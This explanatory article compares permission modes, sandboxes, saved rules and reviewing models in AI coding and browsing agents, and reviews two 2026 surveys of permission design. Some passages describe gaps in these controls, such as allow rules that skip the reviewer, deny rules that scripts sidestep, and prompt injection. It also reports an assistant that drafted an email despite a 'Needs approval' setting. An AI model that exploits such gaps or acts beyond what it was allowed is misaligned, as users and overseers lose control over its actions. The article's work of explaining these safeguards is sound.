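# Autonomy modes in AI agent products and how users raise them

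## What an autonomy setting controls

An autonomy setting in an AI agent product determines how often the agent must stop for a person's approval before it acts. These products write and run code, operate a web browser, or handle errands such as email and shopping. The settings range from requiring the user to approve nearly every step that changes something to letting the agent finish the task without asking.

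Vendors use different names for the autonomy setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has "permission modes", and OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has an "approval policy". The setting matters because an agent usually works with its user's access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command the user could run in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A mistake can therefore delete files, publish private code or alter a live database.

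### From the model's request to the action

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it can act through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or clicking in a browser. A tool call is a structured request for one action, such as running a shell command or sending a web request. The model only writes the request. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, reads it and carries out the action.

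The model proposes actions and the harness executes them, but sources differ on what "agent" means. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably for the software around the model, while Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, reserves "agent" for the whole loop of model, tools and feedback.

Bolin describes the loop for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

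When a tool call arrives, the harness checks it against the user's saved rules and the current permission mode, then runs it, refuses it, or pauses to show the user an approval prompt. In Anthropic's sample from Claude Code, the prompt describes the action ("Run the test suite") and shows the exact command, `npm test`. The user can allow the command once, allow it and save a rule so that matching commands run without asking again, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to a mode that prompts less often. If the user refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

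An approval prompt is useful because the action has no effect until the user answers. The user can catch an overeager action, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised in an attempt to finish the task. The user can also catch actions caused by prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result intended to redirect the agent. Both depend on the user reading the prompt, and people read less carefully as similar prompts pile up (approval fatigue).

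### Asking, reach, review and undoing

An autonomy setting, or permission mode, decides which actions run without an approval prompt. In a manual mode, most actions that change something need the user's approval. A bypass mode, which users often call "YOLO mode", runs nearly everything with no prompt and no reviewer. These modes do not control what a command can access once it is running.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats approval prompts and the sandbox as separate settings that users can combine freely. For example, Codex can run with prompts off and a read-only sandbox on, so that it never asks for approval but also cannot change a file. The flag that OpenAI aliases to `--yolo` removes both the prompts and the sandbox, which may be one reason people confuse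 them. Claude Code's bypass mode removes the prompts and provides no isolation, so Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* tells users to run it only inside a container or virtual machine, which keeps any damage inside that environment.

Sandboxes don't cover every tool an agent uses. The one described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* restricts shell commands and the processes they start, but Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files are controlled by the permission system instead. Similarly, Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, describes the assumption that the built-in sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake. The guide also warns that Claude Code starts with no file restrictions configured,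 so a command the user has approved can read authentication keys or protected data elsewhere on the machine.

The choice of reviewer is also separate. The reviewer is usually the user, but it can be a reviewing model, a second AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In Codex, a single setting sends eligible requests to a reviewing model without changing the sandbox. The model reviews only requests that already needed approval, and actions that stay inside the sandbox go ahead without review. The user sees fewer prompts, but an approved command can reach just as much as before. Anthropic similarly describes its own reviewing model as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

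No mode guarantees that the user can undo an action. Claude Code copies a file before its editing tools change it, and the user can later rewind to that copy. Anthropic warns that rewinding does not restore files changed by shell commands, and it cannot undo changes to remote systems such as databases or deployments. Many people would choose Claude Code's edits-allowed mode because they expect to be able to undo edits. However, the mode also runs a few shell commands inside the project folder without asking, including `rm`, which deletes files. An agent in that mode could therefore delete the only copy of a file, and the user could not recover it by rewinding.

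### A worked example: fixing a test

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a failing test and push the change. The project uses git, a program that records versions of files. A "commit" saves a version on the user's machine, and a "push" sends it to the project's shared copy on a server. The agent might make ten tool calls to do this.

The counts below apply Claude Code's published rules to an invented session. They assume that the user has saved no rules, has no sandbox running and answers every prompt with a one-time yes. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, reading needs no approval, but shell commands and file edits do. Claude Code also treats some shell commands as read-only, including git commands that only display information, and runs them without approval.

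| Tool call | Kind | Manual | Edits allowed | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests (`npm test`) | Command | Prompt | Prompt | None |
| Open the failing test | Read | None | None | None |
| Open the source file it tests | Read | None | None | None |
| Search for other uses of the function | Read | None | None | None |
| Change the source file | Edit | Prompt | None | None |
| Change a helper file | Edit | Prompt | None | None |
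| Run the tests again (`npm test`) | Command | Prompt | Prompt | None |
| Display the changes (`git diff`) | Read-only command | None | None | None |
| Commit the changes (`git commit`) | Command | Prompt | Prompt | None |
| Push to the server (`git push`) | Command and network call | Prompt | Prompt | None |
| **Total prompts** | | **6** | **4** | **0** |

The number of prompts also depends on how the user answers them. If the user saves an allow rule at the first test prompt, the second test run needs no prompt. If the user also allows edits for the rest of the session, the helper file needs no prompt either. Manual mode then produces four prompts instead of six, and the edits-allowed mode produces three instead of four.

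The prompts also differ a good deal in what they protect. The user can rewind both edits and reverse the commit locally with git. The push is harder to undo, because colleagues may then download the change or an automated system may deploy it. Yet the push prompt is the last of six similar dialogs.

`npm test` runs whatever code the project's tests contain, including code the agent has just written. In the edits-allowed mode, the agent can change that code without asking, and the next dialog will still show only `npm test`, so the user can't tell from it what changed.

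Limiting what the agent can reach would change the number of prompts. By default, Codex lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but the sandbox blocks the network and makes git's own records read-only. Under those rules, the agent would probably ask for approval twice during the same task, once to commit and once to push. A vendor can also restrict where the agent pushes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes sandboxed sessions that send their git traffic through a separate program. Whether or not anyone is watching, that program checks, among other things, that a push goes only to the configured branch (a named line of versions).

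### Why typing an instruction does not change the mode

Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. If a user types "stop asking me for permission", the text goes to the model, which may well agree, but Claude Code still shows the next permission prompt. To change the mode, the user has to use a control that Claude Code reads directly, such as a keyboard shortcut, menu, launch option or settings file. An organisation can remove bypass mode through managed settings, which individual users cannot override.

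The same separation applies when a user wants more caution, though it is easier to overlook in that case. The instruction "Don't push anything" affects what the model tries to do but creates no rule in the harness, so in bypass mode nothing would stop the model if it tried to push. A deny rule would block the push, because Claude Code applies deny rules in every mode.

Claude Code is a partial exception when its reviewing model is active, because that model reads the user's messages and treats a stated boundary as a reason to block. But it looks for the boundary in the conversation each time, and the boundary can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

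Claude Code's plan mode instructs the model to research and propose changes without making them, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. If the user started the session with bypass mode available, the model still receives this instruction, but the harness doesn't enforce it, so any edit the model attempts while planning runs.

Models receive information about the setting. Codex, for instance, sends the model a description of the sandbox and guidance on when to request approval, then sends a new message when the user changes either setting. This helps the model avoid attempting actions that would be blocked. The operating system enforces the sandbox regardless of how the model responds to these messages.

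### From confirming each step to choosing a mode

Step-by-step confirmation arrived with the first widely used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. On March 30, 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that splits a goal into smaller tasks and works through them. Within weeks, Fortune (2023) described it and a similar program, BabyAGI, as a way to turn a model that normally only outputs words into an assistant that acts across the internet.

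AutoGPT paused after each action. According to the project's early instructions, *Auto GPT*, the user typed `y` to authorise one command, `y -N` to authorise the next N commands, or `n` to quit. AutoGPT could ask the user only for permission to take the next step. Tom's Hardware complained about this after AutoGPT produced generic web copy without asking for any details.

At the other end of the range, AutoGPT's user guide describes a "Continuous Mode" that users choose at launch. It runs "without user authorization, 100% automated", and the guide advises against using it. A separate setting already controlled file access. The agent could use files only in its own workspace folder unless the user turned that restriction off.

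In June 2023 OpenAI added tool calls to its models' API. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explained that the model would output a structured request, and advised developers to add a confirmation step before actions with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A critical essay, *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, pointed out that OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT plugins had required user confirmation before taking actions, but that the new feature did not. Whoever wrote the harness now decided whether a confirmation prompt appeared.

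The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 let users choose from several autonomy modes. OpenAI launched the terminal version of Codex in April 2025, and its users can now change permissions during a session by typing a command. Claude Code users cycle through modes with a keyboard shortcut or pick one from a selector. AutoGPT's `y -N` approved a set number of steps regardless of what they were, while current modes mostly grant permission by type of action, allowing edits but holding back other commands. Another option has a model review each action. Anthropic still labelled this option in Claude Code a research preview in May 2026, but by November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions.

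## Permission modes in coding agents

Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot in VS Code, and Cursor each have a permission mode that asks the user fairly often, one that passes some actions to a reviewing model, and one that runs nearly everything. Modes with similar names can still behave quite differently, mostly because some vendors tie the sandbox to the mode and others make it a separate setting.

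The table shows the permission schemes as the vendors described them between September and November 2026. The sources are Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions guide), Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and Cursor's *Run Modes*. The table leaves out most saved rules, which can tighten or loosen many of these settings.

| Product | Setting | Runs with no review | Sandbox | Who reviews the rest |
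|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual (`default`) | Reads and read-only commands | Separate switch | The user |
| Claude Code | `acceptEdits` | Also file edits and seven file commands, inside the project folder | Separate switch | The user |
| Claude Code | `plan` | Reads; no edits until the user approves a plan | Separate switch | A reviewing model, or the user if auto mode is unavailable |
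| Claude Code | `auto` | Reads, and edits inside the project folder | Separate switch | A reviewing model |
| Claude Code | `dontAsk` | Reads, read-only commands and anything the user approved in advance | Separate switch | Nobody: Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Separate switch; Anthropic advises a container | The user, for a few exceptions |
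| Codex | Ask for approval | Reads, edits and routine commands in the project folder | On | The user |
| Codex | Approve for me | The same | On | A reviewing model |
| Codex | Full access | Nearly everything | Off | Nobody |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual | Common read-only commands and whatever the user's settings approve | Separate switch | The user |
| Copilot in VS Code | Assisted | Little: a model assesses each tool call | Separate switch | A reviewing model, then the user |
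| Copilot in VS Code | Allow all | Everything | Separate switch | Nobody |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Calls on the user's allowlist, and commands that can run in the sandbox | On, for shell commands | A reviewing model, then sometimes the user |
| Cursor | Allowlist | Calls on the allowlist, and sandboxed commands if the sandbox is on | Optional | The user |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Everything | Off | Nobody |

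### Claude Code's six modes

Manual mode and `acceptEdits` are the manual and edits-allowed modes from the earlier worked example. Anthropic recommends `acceptEdits` to people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each edit.

`dontAsk` is one of the strictest modes, despite its name. Claude Code refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user, so the agent can do only what needs no approval or what the user approved in advance. The agent also can't use its tool for asking the user a question. Anthropic intends the mode for unattended automated jobs. For example, a test server might start Claude Code with permission to read files and run `npm test`, and the job would never hang waiting for an answer.

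When the user accepts a plan in plan mode, they also choose whether the agent carries it out in auto mode or asks them to approve each edit. If they launched the session with bypass mode enabled, the auto mode option is replaced by one that switches to bypass mode for the rest of the session. A single answer can therefore approve a plan and remove nearly all the checks on how the agent carries it out.

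In auto mode, a reviewing model decides whether to allow most actions other than reading files and editing the project. Claude Code also nudges the agent to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions. Someone who chooses auto mode to avoid permission prompts may therefore also get fewer questions about what they meant.

Bypass mode is harder to enter. The user has to enable it at launch, and on Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox. Once enabled, the mode is added to the list that users step through with a keyboard shortcut. It comes just before auto mode, so users who have both modes available pass through bypass mode on the way to auto mode.

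### Actions that no mode approves

Anthropic lists a few actions that Claude Code does not approve automatically in any mode:

- calls that match an ask rule, which is a saved instruction to prompt every time;
- tools for outside services that the user's organisation has set to ask;
- tools that need an answer from the user, such as the one that asks a question;
- deletions with `rm` or `rmdir` that target a "critical path" such as the user's home folder;
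- some messages between the user's separate Claude Code sessions;
- reads outside the project folders, if the user has turned on a setting that blocks them.

In bypass mode, these actions still trigger a prompt, or a refusal when nobody can answer one. Most items on the list depend on something a user or an organisation set up earlier. The deletion check is the only item that protects the user's files without setup.

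That check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so another command could delete the same folder. Anthropic warns that the check can also miss some `rm` and `rmdir` commands. In auto and bypass modes, the terminal prompt counts down for two minutes and then Claude Code refuses the command, which lets an unattended session carry on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code immediately refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

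Since version 2.1.311, Claude Code users can also switch off this last prompt by setting the launch variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. In bypass mode, the agent can then delete the whole home folder without asking. Anthropic advises using the variable only in an isolated environment that contains nothing the user needs to keep.

### Codex's two controls

Each entry in Codex's menu selects a combination of settings. "Ask for approval" combines the `workspace-write` sandbox, the `on-request` approval policy and the user as reviewer. "Approve for me" keeps the same sandbox but sends requests to a reviewing model. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, full access combines `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox, with `never`, which removes the approval prompts.

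Users can also set the two controls directly. The sandbox mode can be `read-only`, `workspace-write` or `danger-full-access`. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) lists the approval policy values that still work: `on-request`, `never` and a "granular" form. The granular form divides prompts into five categories, such as requests to leave the sandbox and prompts from outside tools, and the user chooses which to keep. Codex automatically rejects requests in the other categories, so turning one off reduces both the number of prompts and what the agent can do.

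Older Codex guides list settings that no longer work. OpenAI retired the `untrusted` policy in version 0.149.0, released on August 20, 2026. When Crosley left the old value in the settings of the next release, Codex would not start a session. OpenAI's documentation still listed `untrusted` five days after the change, but Inventive HQ reports that the current documentation lists it as unsupported. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* had already marked another value, `on-failure`, as deprecated, and the launch flag now accepts only `on-request` and `never`. OpenAI has also dropped the `--full-auto` shortcut for unattended runs. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) dates the removal to an early build of version 0.152.0.

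The loss of `untrusted` matters because it was the closest thing Codex had to a manual mode. Under it, Codex ran commands it recognised as safe reads and asked before anything that could change the system. Under `on-request`, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt. Crosley considers this less safe than `untrusted` when the agent can write to the project folder. A user can still choose the `read-only` sandbox, but then the agent must also ask before making edits.

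Users can also get frequent prompts by marking a whole project as untrusted in Codex. In such a project, Codex now asks before every command unless a saved rule allows it. This setting is separate from the retired policy of the same name, so replacing every "untrusted" in the settings would damage it too.

### Copilot and Cursor

VS Code's three permission levels apply to one chat session at a time. A separate setting turns on a sandbox that limits which files and websites terminal commands can reach, even when the user chooses Allow all. Microsoft labels the sandbox a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows, and it doesn't cover every tool. Users can't choose the level for sessions that work in a separate copy of the project, called a worktree, because these always use Allow all.

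In the current version of Copilot, Autopilot is an agent mode, which users select from a different menu than the permission levels. It approves every tool call, retries after errors and automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work. Under the Allow all permission level, the agent can still stop to ask the user a question, such as which of two designs they prefer. An experimental version of Autopilot also uses a separate model to determine when the task is finished. Autopilot remains a permission level in the older "Local" version of the agent, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027.

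VS Code can also run Claude and Codex in place of Copilot, and each has its own modes. Claude sessions offer "Edit automatically", "Request approval" and "Plan". Codex sessions offer "Default Permissions", "Auto-Review" and "Full Access". Users who switch agents in the same window therefore have to learn new labels, and Codex's labels in VS Code differ slightly from those in OpenAI's own app.

Cursor recommends its Auto-review mode for most people. In this mode, Cursor runs calls on the user's allowlist immediately, runs other shell commands in the sandbox when possible, and sends the rest to a reviewing model. Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in May 2026, so new users can't choose it, but Allowlist mode with an empty list does the same thing. Separate protections can require approval for deleting files, changing files outside the project or using the browser. These settings don't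 apply to Cursor's cloud agents, which run on dedicated machines and never ask for approval.

The products also differ in what happens when the reviewing model does not approve an action. Copilot's Assisted level prompts the user. Claude Code normally tells the agent that the action was blocked and why, and the user can find the block in a list of recent ones. In Cursor, the agent partly determines which blocked actions the user sees, because it may try another approach or decide that the action makes sense anyway, in which case the user gets a prompt.

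### How rules and the mode decide one call

Saved rules can override the mode. Suppose the agent wants to run `git push` in Claude Code. The outcome depends on which deny, ask or allow rule matches the command and which mode is active:

| Strictest matching rule | Manual | `auto` | `dontAsk` | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ask rule | Prompt | Prompt | Refused | Prompt |
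| Allow rule | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| No rule | Prompt | Reviewing model decides | Refused | Runs |

Claude Code in effect works down the table. A deny rule blocks the call in every mode. If there is none, an ask rule prompts the user, except in `dontAsk` mode, which refuses the call instead of waiting for an answer. If neither rule applies, an allow rule lets the call run, though it has no effect in bypass mode, where the call would run anyway. The mode determines the outcome only if no rule has already done so.

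In auto mode, this order can let through commands that the reviewing model would normally block, such as a force push, which can overwrite other people's work on the server. Anthropic states that calls matching an allow rule resolve immediately, before the reviewing model checks them. A user who once saved an allow rule for every command starting with `git push` would therefore have approved force pushes too. An ask rule for `git push` would restore the prompt.

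Anthropic limits this effect for the broadest rules. While a session is in auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as a rule for all shell commands or for anything starting with `python`. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply. The reviewing model also checks changes to certain sensitive files, including git's own records and the agent's settings, even when an allow rule matches.

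Another weakness of rules is that they match commands as the agent writes them, so a deny rule for `git push` doesn't match `./release.sh`, even if that script pushes the code. A "mod", an extension the user has installed, can also approve some calls that match a deny rule.

The other products use similar rules with different meanings. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, with forbid ranking above prompt and prompt above allow. Crosley quotes OpenAI's definition of an allow rule as permission to run the command outside the sandbox without a prompt. An allow rule in Claude Code only skips the approval prompt, while one in Codex can also let the command reach things outside the sandbox.

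In VS Code, users mark each command as `true` or `false`, and `false` takes priority. If a line combines several commands, all of them must match a `true` rule before the line runs automatically. However, `false` only means "ask first" and doesn't block the command. Microsoft says current Copilot sessions can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before checking the rules. A user who marks a command `false` and then turns on the sandbox may therefore stop seeing the prompt they asked for.

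### Why the modes don't form one ladder

Claude Code's permission modes fall roughly on a single scale, from most careful to most autonomous. Claude Code prompts the user about the most actions in manual mode, fewer in `acceptEdits`, very few in auto mode and almost none in bypass mode.

But moving up that scale doesn't always give the agent more freedom. In `acceptEdits`, the agent can use `rm -rf` to delete an old folder inside the project without review. In auto mode, the same command goes to the reviewing model, which by default blocks commands that permanently destroy files that existed before the session. `dontAsk` has no clear place on the scale. It never interrupts the user, much like bypass mode, but the agent can do less than in manual mode, where the user can approve actions.

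The sandbox makes the ranking even less certain. Anthropic suggests combining manual mode with a sandbox that lets commands inside it run without approval. One person in manual mode could therefore see a prompt for nearly every command while another sees only a few.

The scale fits Codex much worse. An agent with the `workspace-write` sandbox and the `never` policy won't stop to ask for approval, but by default it can't use the network or change files outside the workspace. An agent with `danger-full-access` and `on-request` may stop to ask, but it can access everything its user can. The first has less supervision and the second has more access, so it isn't obvious which has more autonomy.

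The effect of the approval policy also depends on the sandbox. Under `on-request`, Codex mainly asks for approval when the agent wants to leave the sandbox or use the network. Crosley points out that `danger-full-access` removes both reasons for asking, because there is no sandbox to leave and the network is already open. Some prompts remain, including those from saved rules and outside tools, but a user who chose this combination expecting full power with regular check-ins would get very few.

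The three options in Codex's menu don't increase autonomy in equal steps. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, moving from "Ask for approval" to "Approve for me" changes only who answers approval requests. Moving from "Approve for me" to "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the reviewer.

Products are harder to compare because they use similar names for different modes. In Codex's "Auto" preset, the user answers the approval prompts, whereas in Claude Code's auto mode, a model makes most of those decisions. Copilot's `/yolo` turns off approval prompts but leaves an enabled sandbox running, while Codex's `--yolo` turns off both. A company that allows or bans "auto" or "YOLO" mode across several products would therefore be allowing or banning different behavior in each one.

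### Two surveys of permission designs

Two academic surveys from 2026 criticise the choices that agent products give their users. One covers 21 research proposals, and the other covers 21 products in use.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. They examined how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into something it can check, and what enforces it while the agent works. Twelve were designed to keep the user's effort low, eleven gave their policies a formal basis, and twelve used enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three aims, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

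Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, and Codex. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model that they could not inspect or control well. In one test of the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the request as not requiring approval, so the label was misleading. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt, but that explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

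Michael and Roesner's criticism applies only partly to coding agents. They describe Claude Code's auto mode as using a model to decide on all actions, but file reads, most project edits and calls that match a rule usually skip the model. Users also have some control over the models that review actions. OpenAI publishes Codex's default review policy and lets users write their own, and Cursor accepts plain-English instructions, such as asking for approval before every command that uses Amazon's cloud service. But a model has to interpret those instructions, so users can't be sure it will apply them every time. Michael and Roesner also found that users can't turn Codex's reviewer on for some tools and off for others in the same session.

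*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 academic papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026. Sixteen of the systems let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. None labelled data by how far the agent should trust it or used "intent anchoring", which checks each action against the user's original request, although researchers had studied both.

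Wang and colleagues take this gap as support for the view that people must stay involved in security decisions. They argue that users' requests are often vague and that only the user knows some of what determines whether an action is acceptable. A reviewing model may also be misled by the same planted instructions as the agent it reviews. But they think current products involve people badly. Approval prompts protect well but wear users out, and written policies either require specialist skill or work only if the agent follows them. Boundaries tend to widen as users click "always allow", and they found only two systems with any way to narrow them.

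That last count seems to depend on a narrow definition. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they tried let users change permissions over time. Cowork was one exception, since users couldn't withdraw access to a folder within a session. VS Code now has a command that clears every saved approval, but users have to remember to run it. That differs from a product that detects when permissions have grown too broad and suggests removing some.

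The argument from what vendors ship has also weakened quickly. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. By November 2026, all four products in the comparison table offered a reviewing model, and Claude Code's is meant to block actions that go beyond the user's request, which is close to intent anchoring. If vendors' choices were evidence for human approval in April, they are now partly evidence against it. The argument about missing information remains stronger. If a user asks an agent to "clean up the old branches", a reviewing model may lack information about which ones a colleague still needs.

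## Permission settings in browsing and assistant products

Browsing agents and personal assistants have permission settings much like those of coding agents, but most of their useful actions affect other people. In the earlier example of fixing a test, only the push was meant to send anything to another machine. An assistant that books a table, emails a landlord or orders shoes has to interact with an outside person or business on almost every job, and the user often can't undo the result.

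Claude in Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms. It can also run as part of Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork. OpenAI offers a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer as part of ChatGPT Work. It also offers Dots, personal agents that keep working while the user is away. Meta launched a rival personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Google has built a browsing agent into Chrome.

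The table shows the main settings for four of these products. It draws on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). For Dots, it relies on two accounts of OpenAI's launches, Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) and Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026).

| Product | What the user can set | Starting point | What always needs the user | What a connected or signed-in account allows |
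|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Manual, automatic or no approvals; permission per website | Automatic in the Cowork side panel (August 2026) | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations, changing permission settings | Acting on pages in the user's own browser, except for banned actions such as purchases |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Which websites it may open | Ask about each new website | Payments, bookings and other commitments that are hard to reverse | Further tasks on the site until the sign-in expires |
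| Dots | Which apps to connect | Reads connected apps in the background | Sensitive actions, including purchases | Reading without a request from the user |
| Muse | Access to each service, such as reading email or also sending it | Asks before sensitive actions | Purchases and emails | Whatever level of access the user chose |

### Modes and starting settings

Claude in Chrome is the closest of these products to a coding agent. In "Manually approve" mode, Claude asks before acting. In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. After blocking an action, it looks for another way or asks the user. If it keeps blocking actions, it goes back to asking at every step. "Skip all approvals" is the bypass mode.

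The automatic mode was the default in the Cowork side panel in August 2026, before Anthropic changed the defaults in its Claude apps that October. The side panel remembers the user's last choice, so someone who turns off approvals for one task will start the next session with approvals off. The automatic mode also uses more of the user's allowance than the other modes, which gives heavy users a reason to switch to another mode.

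Manual mode differs by side panel. In the older panel, Claude first proposes a plan listing the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again only for extra websites or sensitive actions. In the Cowork panel there is no plan, and Claude asks before each action. Users of the older panel see far fewer permission prompts, but they approve the plan before Claude has seen the pages.

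The three settings in ChatGPT's cloud browser control only which websites the agent may open. "Always ask" is the default. "Auto approve" has ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets the agent open any site, and OpenAI advises against it. Even with "Always allow", the user must still separately confirm a payment or booking.

Muse users set access service by service. They can also adjust how proactive Muse is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Proactiveness is a different kind of autonomy from permission to act. A passive agent with permission to send email could do more damage on a single request than a very proactive agent with read-only access, which would make many suggestions but carry out few of them.

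Other vendors chose different defaults. xAI's assistant, Grok Bot, has a reviewing system turned on by default that either lets an action run or has the assistant ask first, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*. Mistral's assistant stops before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an outside system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*.

### Permission for each website

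Per-website permission is the nearest equivalent in a browser to a coding agent's project folder. When the agent tries to use a new site, the product applies the user's saved choice to allow or block it. If there is no saved choice, the product asks the user or, in some modes, has a model decide. Organisations that use Claude in Chrome can add their own lists of approved and blocked sites, and a site the organisation blocks stays blocked even if the user has allowed it.

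Permission to use a site covers different actions in different products. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, allowing a site lets the agent use it but doesn't approve important actions there. In Claude in Chrome, "Always allow actions on this site" also covers clicking and typing, but Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation.

Sending a message isn't on that list. Suppose a user in manual mode always allows their webmail site so that Claude can sort the inbox. Anthropic's published rules prohibit Claude from permanently deleting an email, but they don't guarantee a prompt before it sends one. Anthropic advises people to watch closely, or consider manual mode, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. That advice offers little protection to someone who has already given the webmail site standing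 permission.

Trusting a whole website is also imprecise, because a shop's own content may be safe while a customer review on the same page contains a prompt injection. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users to start with sites they trust and to avoid content written by unknown people, which rules out much ordinary shopping research.

Not every vendor requires a person to approve access to new websites. OpenAI lets Codex's reviewing model do so when Codex is using a browser, but requests to use a desktop application still go directly to the user.

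### Confirming purchases and messages

A coding agent's harness can identify a `git push` command, but a browsing agent's tool call may specify only a click at a certain point on the page, and the same kind of click can open a menu or place an order. If a model decides which clicks need confirmation, whether the user is asked depends on the model's judgement. OpenAI words its claim fairly carefully, saying that it has *designed* ChatGPT to ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment.

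Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from buying anything, creating accounts, trading investments or permanently deleting files and messages, whatever the mode. It also prohibits Claude in Chrome from following instructions found in emails or web pages. Anthropic doesn't explain how these bans are enforced. The ban on following instructions can hardly be a fixed rule, because applying it requires judging whether a piece of text is an instruction and whether the user wanted it followed.

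Anthropic also tells users that Claude won't pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode, but elsewhere in the same guide it lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including entering sensitive information. It is safer to assume that the mode removes most prompts and not to rely on any that remain.

Payment services offer a firmer check because they operate outside the model. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for Dots in November 2026. The Dot helps prepare the order, then the user reviews the items and total, selects a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). A web page might mislead the agent into trying to buy the wrong thing, but the agent can't complete this check for the user. The Wallet also replaces the card details with a payment token.

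Muse asks for separate approval of each purchase, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). One of its payment routes then issues a virtual card limited to the approved purchase, which should stop the agent from spending the money on anything else.

These checks are better at catching payment problems than mistakes in the order. GeekRadar gives the example of an order with the right price but the wrong shoe size. The total looks correct and the payment is authorised, so the user has to read the order itself to notice the mistake.

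A limited card can restrict an agent's spending, but messages have no equivalent safeguard. Once the agent can send email from the user's account, any approval prompt the product shows is the last check. Meta has Muse ask before sending an email, and that prompt has to cover the recipient, the contents and any attachment. A user who checks only the recipient before approving could still send a private document to the intended recipient by mistake.

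Purchases may not always require confirmation either. Steele reports that OpenAI wants its agents to have more control eventually. The cloud browser has already changed quickly. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said the browser worked only on public pages, and that a task would stop if a site required a password or payment. By November, the browser could sign in to sites, and OpenAI's examples of actions needing confirmation included making a payment.

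### Watching the agent on sensitive sites

Some agents have required users to watch them work on sensitive sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites in ChatGPT agent, a product the company has since retired. Operator, the browsing agent that OpenAI folded into ChatGPT agent, also had a watch mode, which paused the work if the user became inactive or left the page.

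Watch mode makes sense for an inbox, where a harmful action might take one click and no single prompt would show the pattern. But it conflicts with products vendors now sell, such as Muse, Dots and the cloud browser, which are supposed to work after the user closes the app. OpenAI lists no watch mode for the cloud browser, which instead pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Muse users can open a view of the browser, take control or stop the task, but they don't have to watch.

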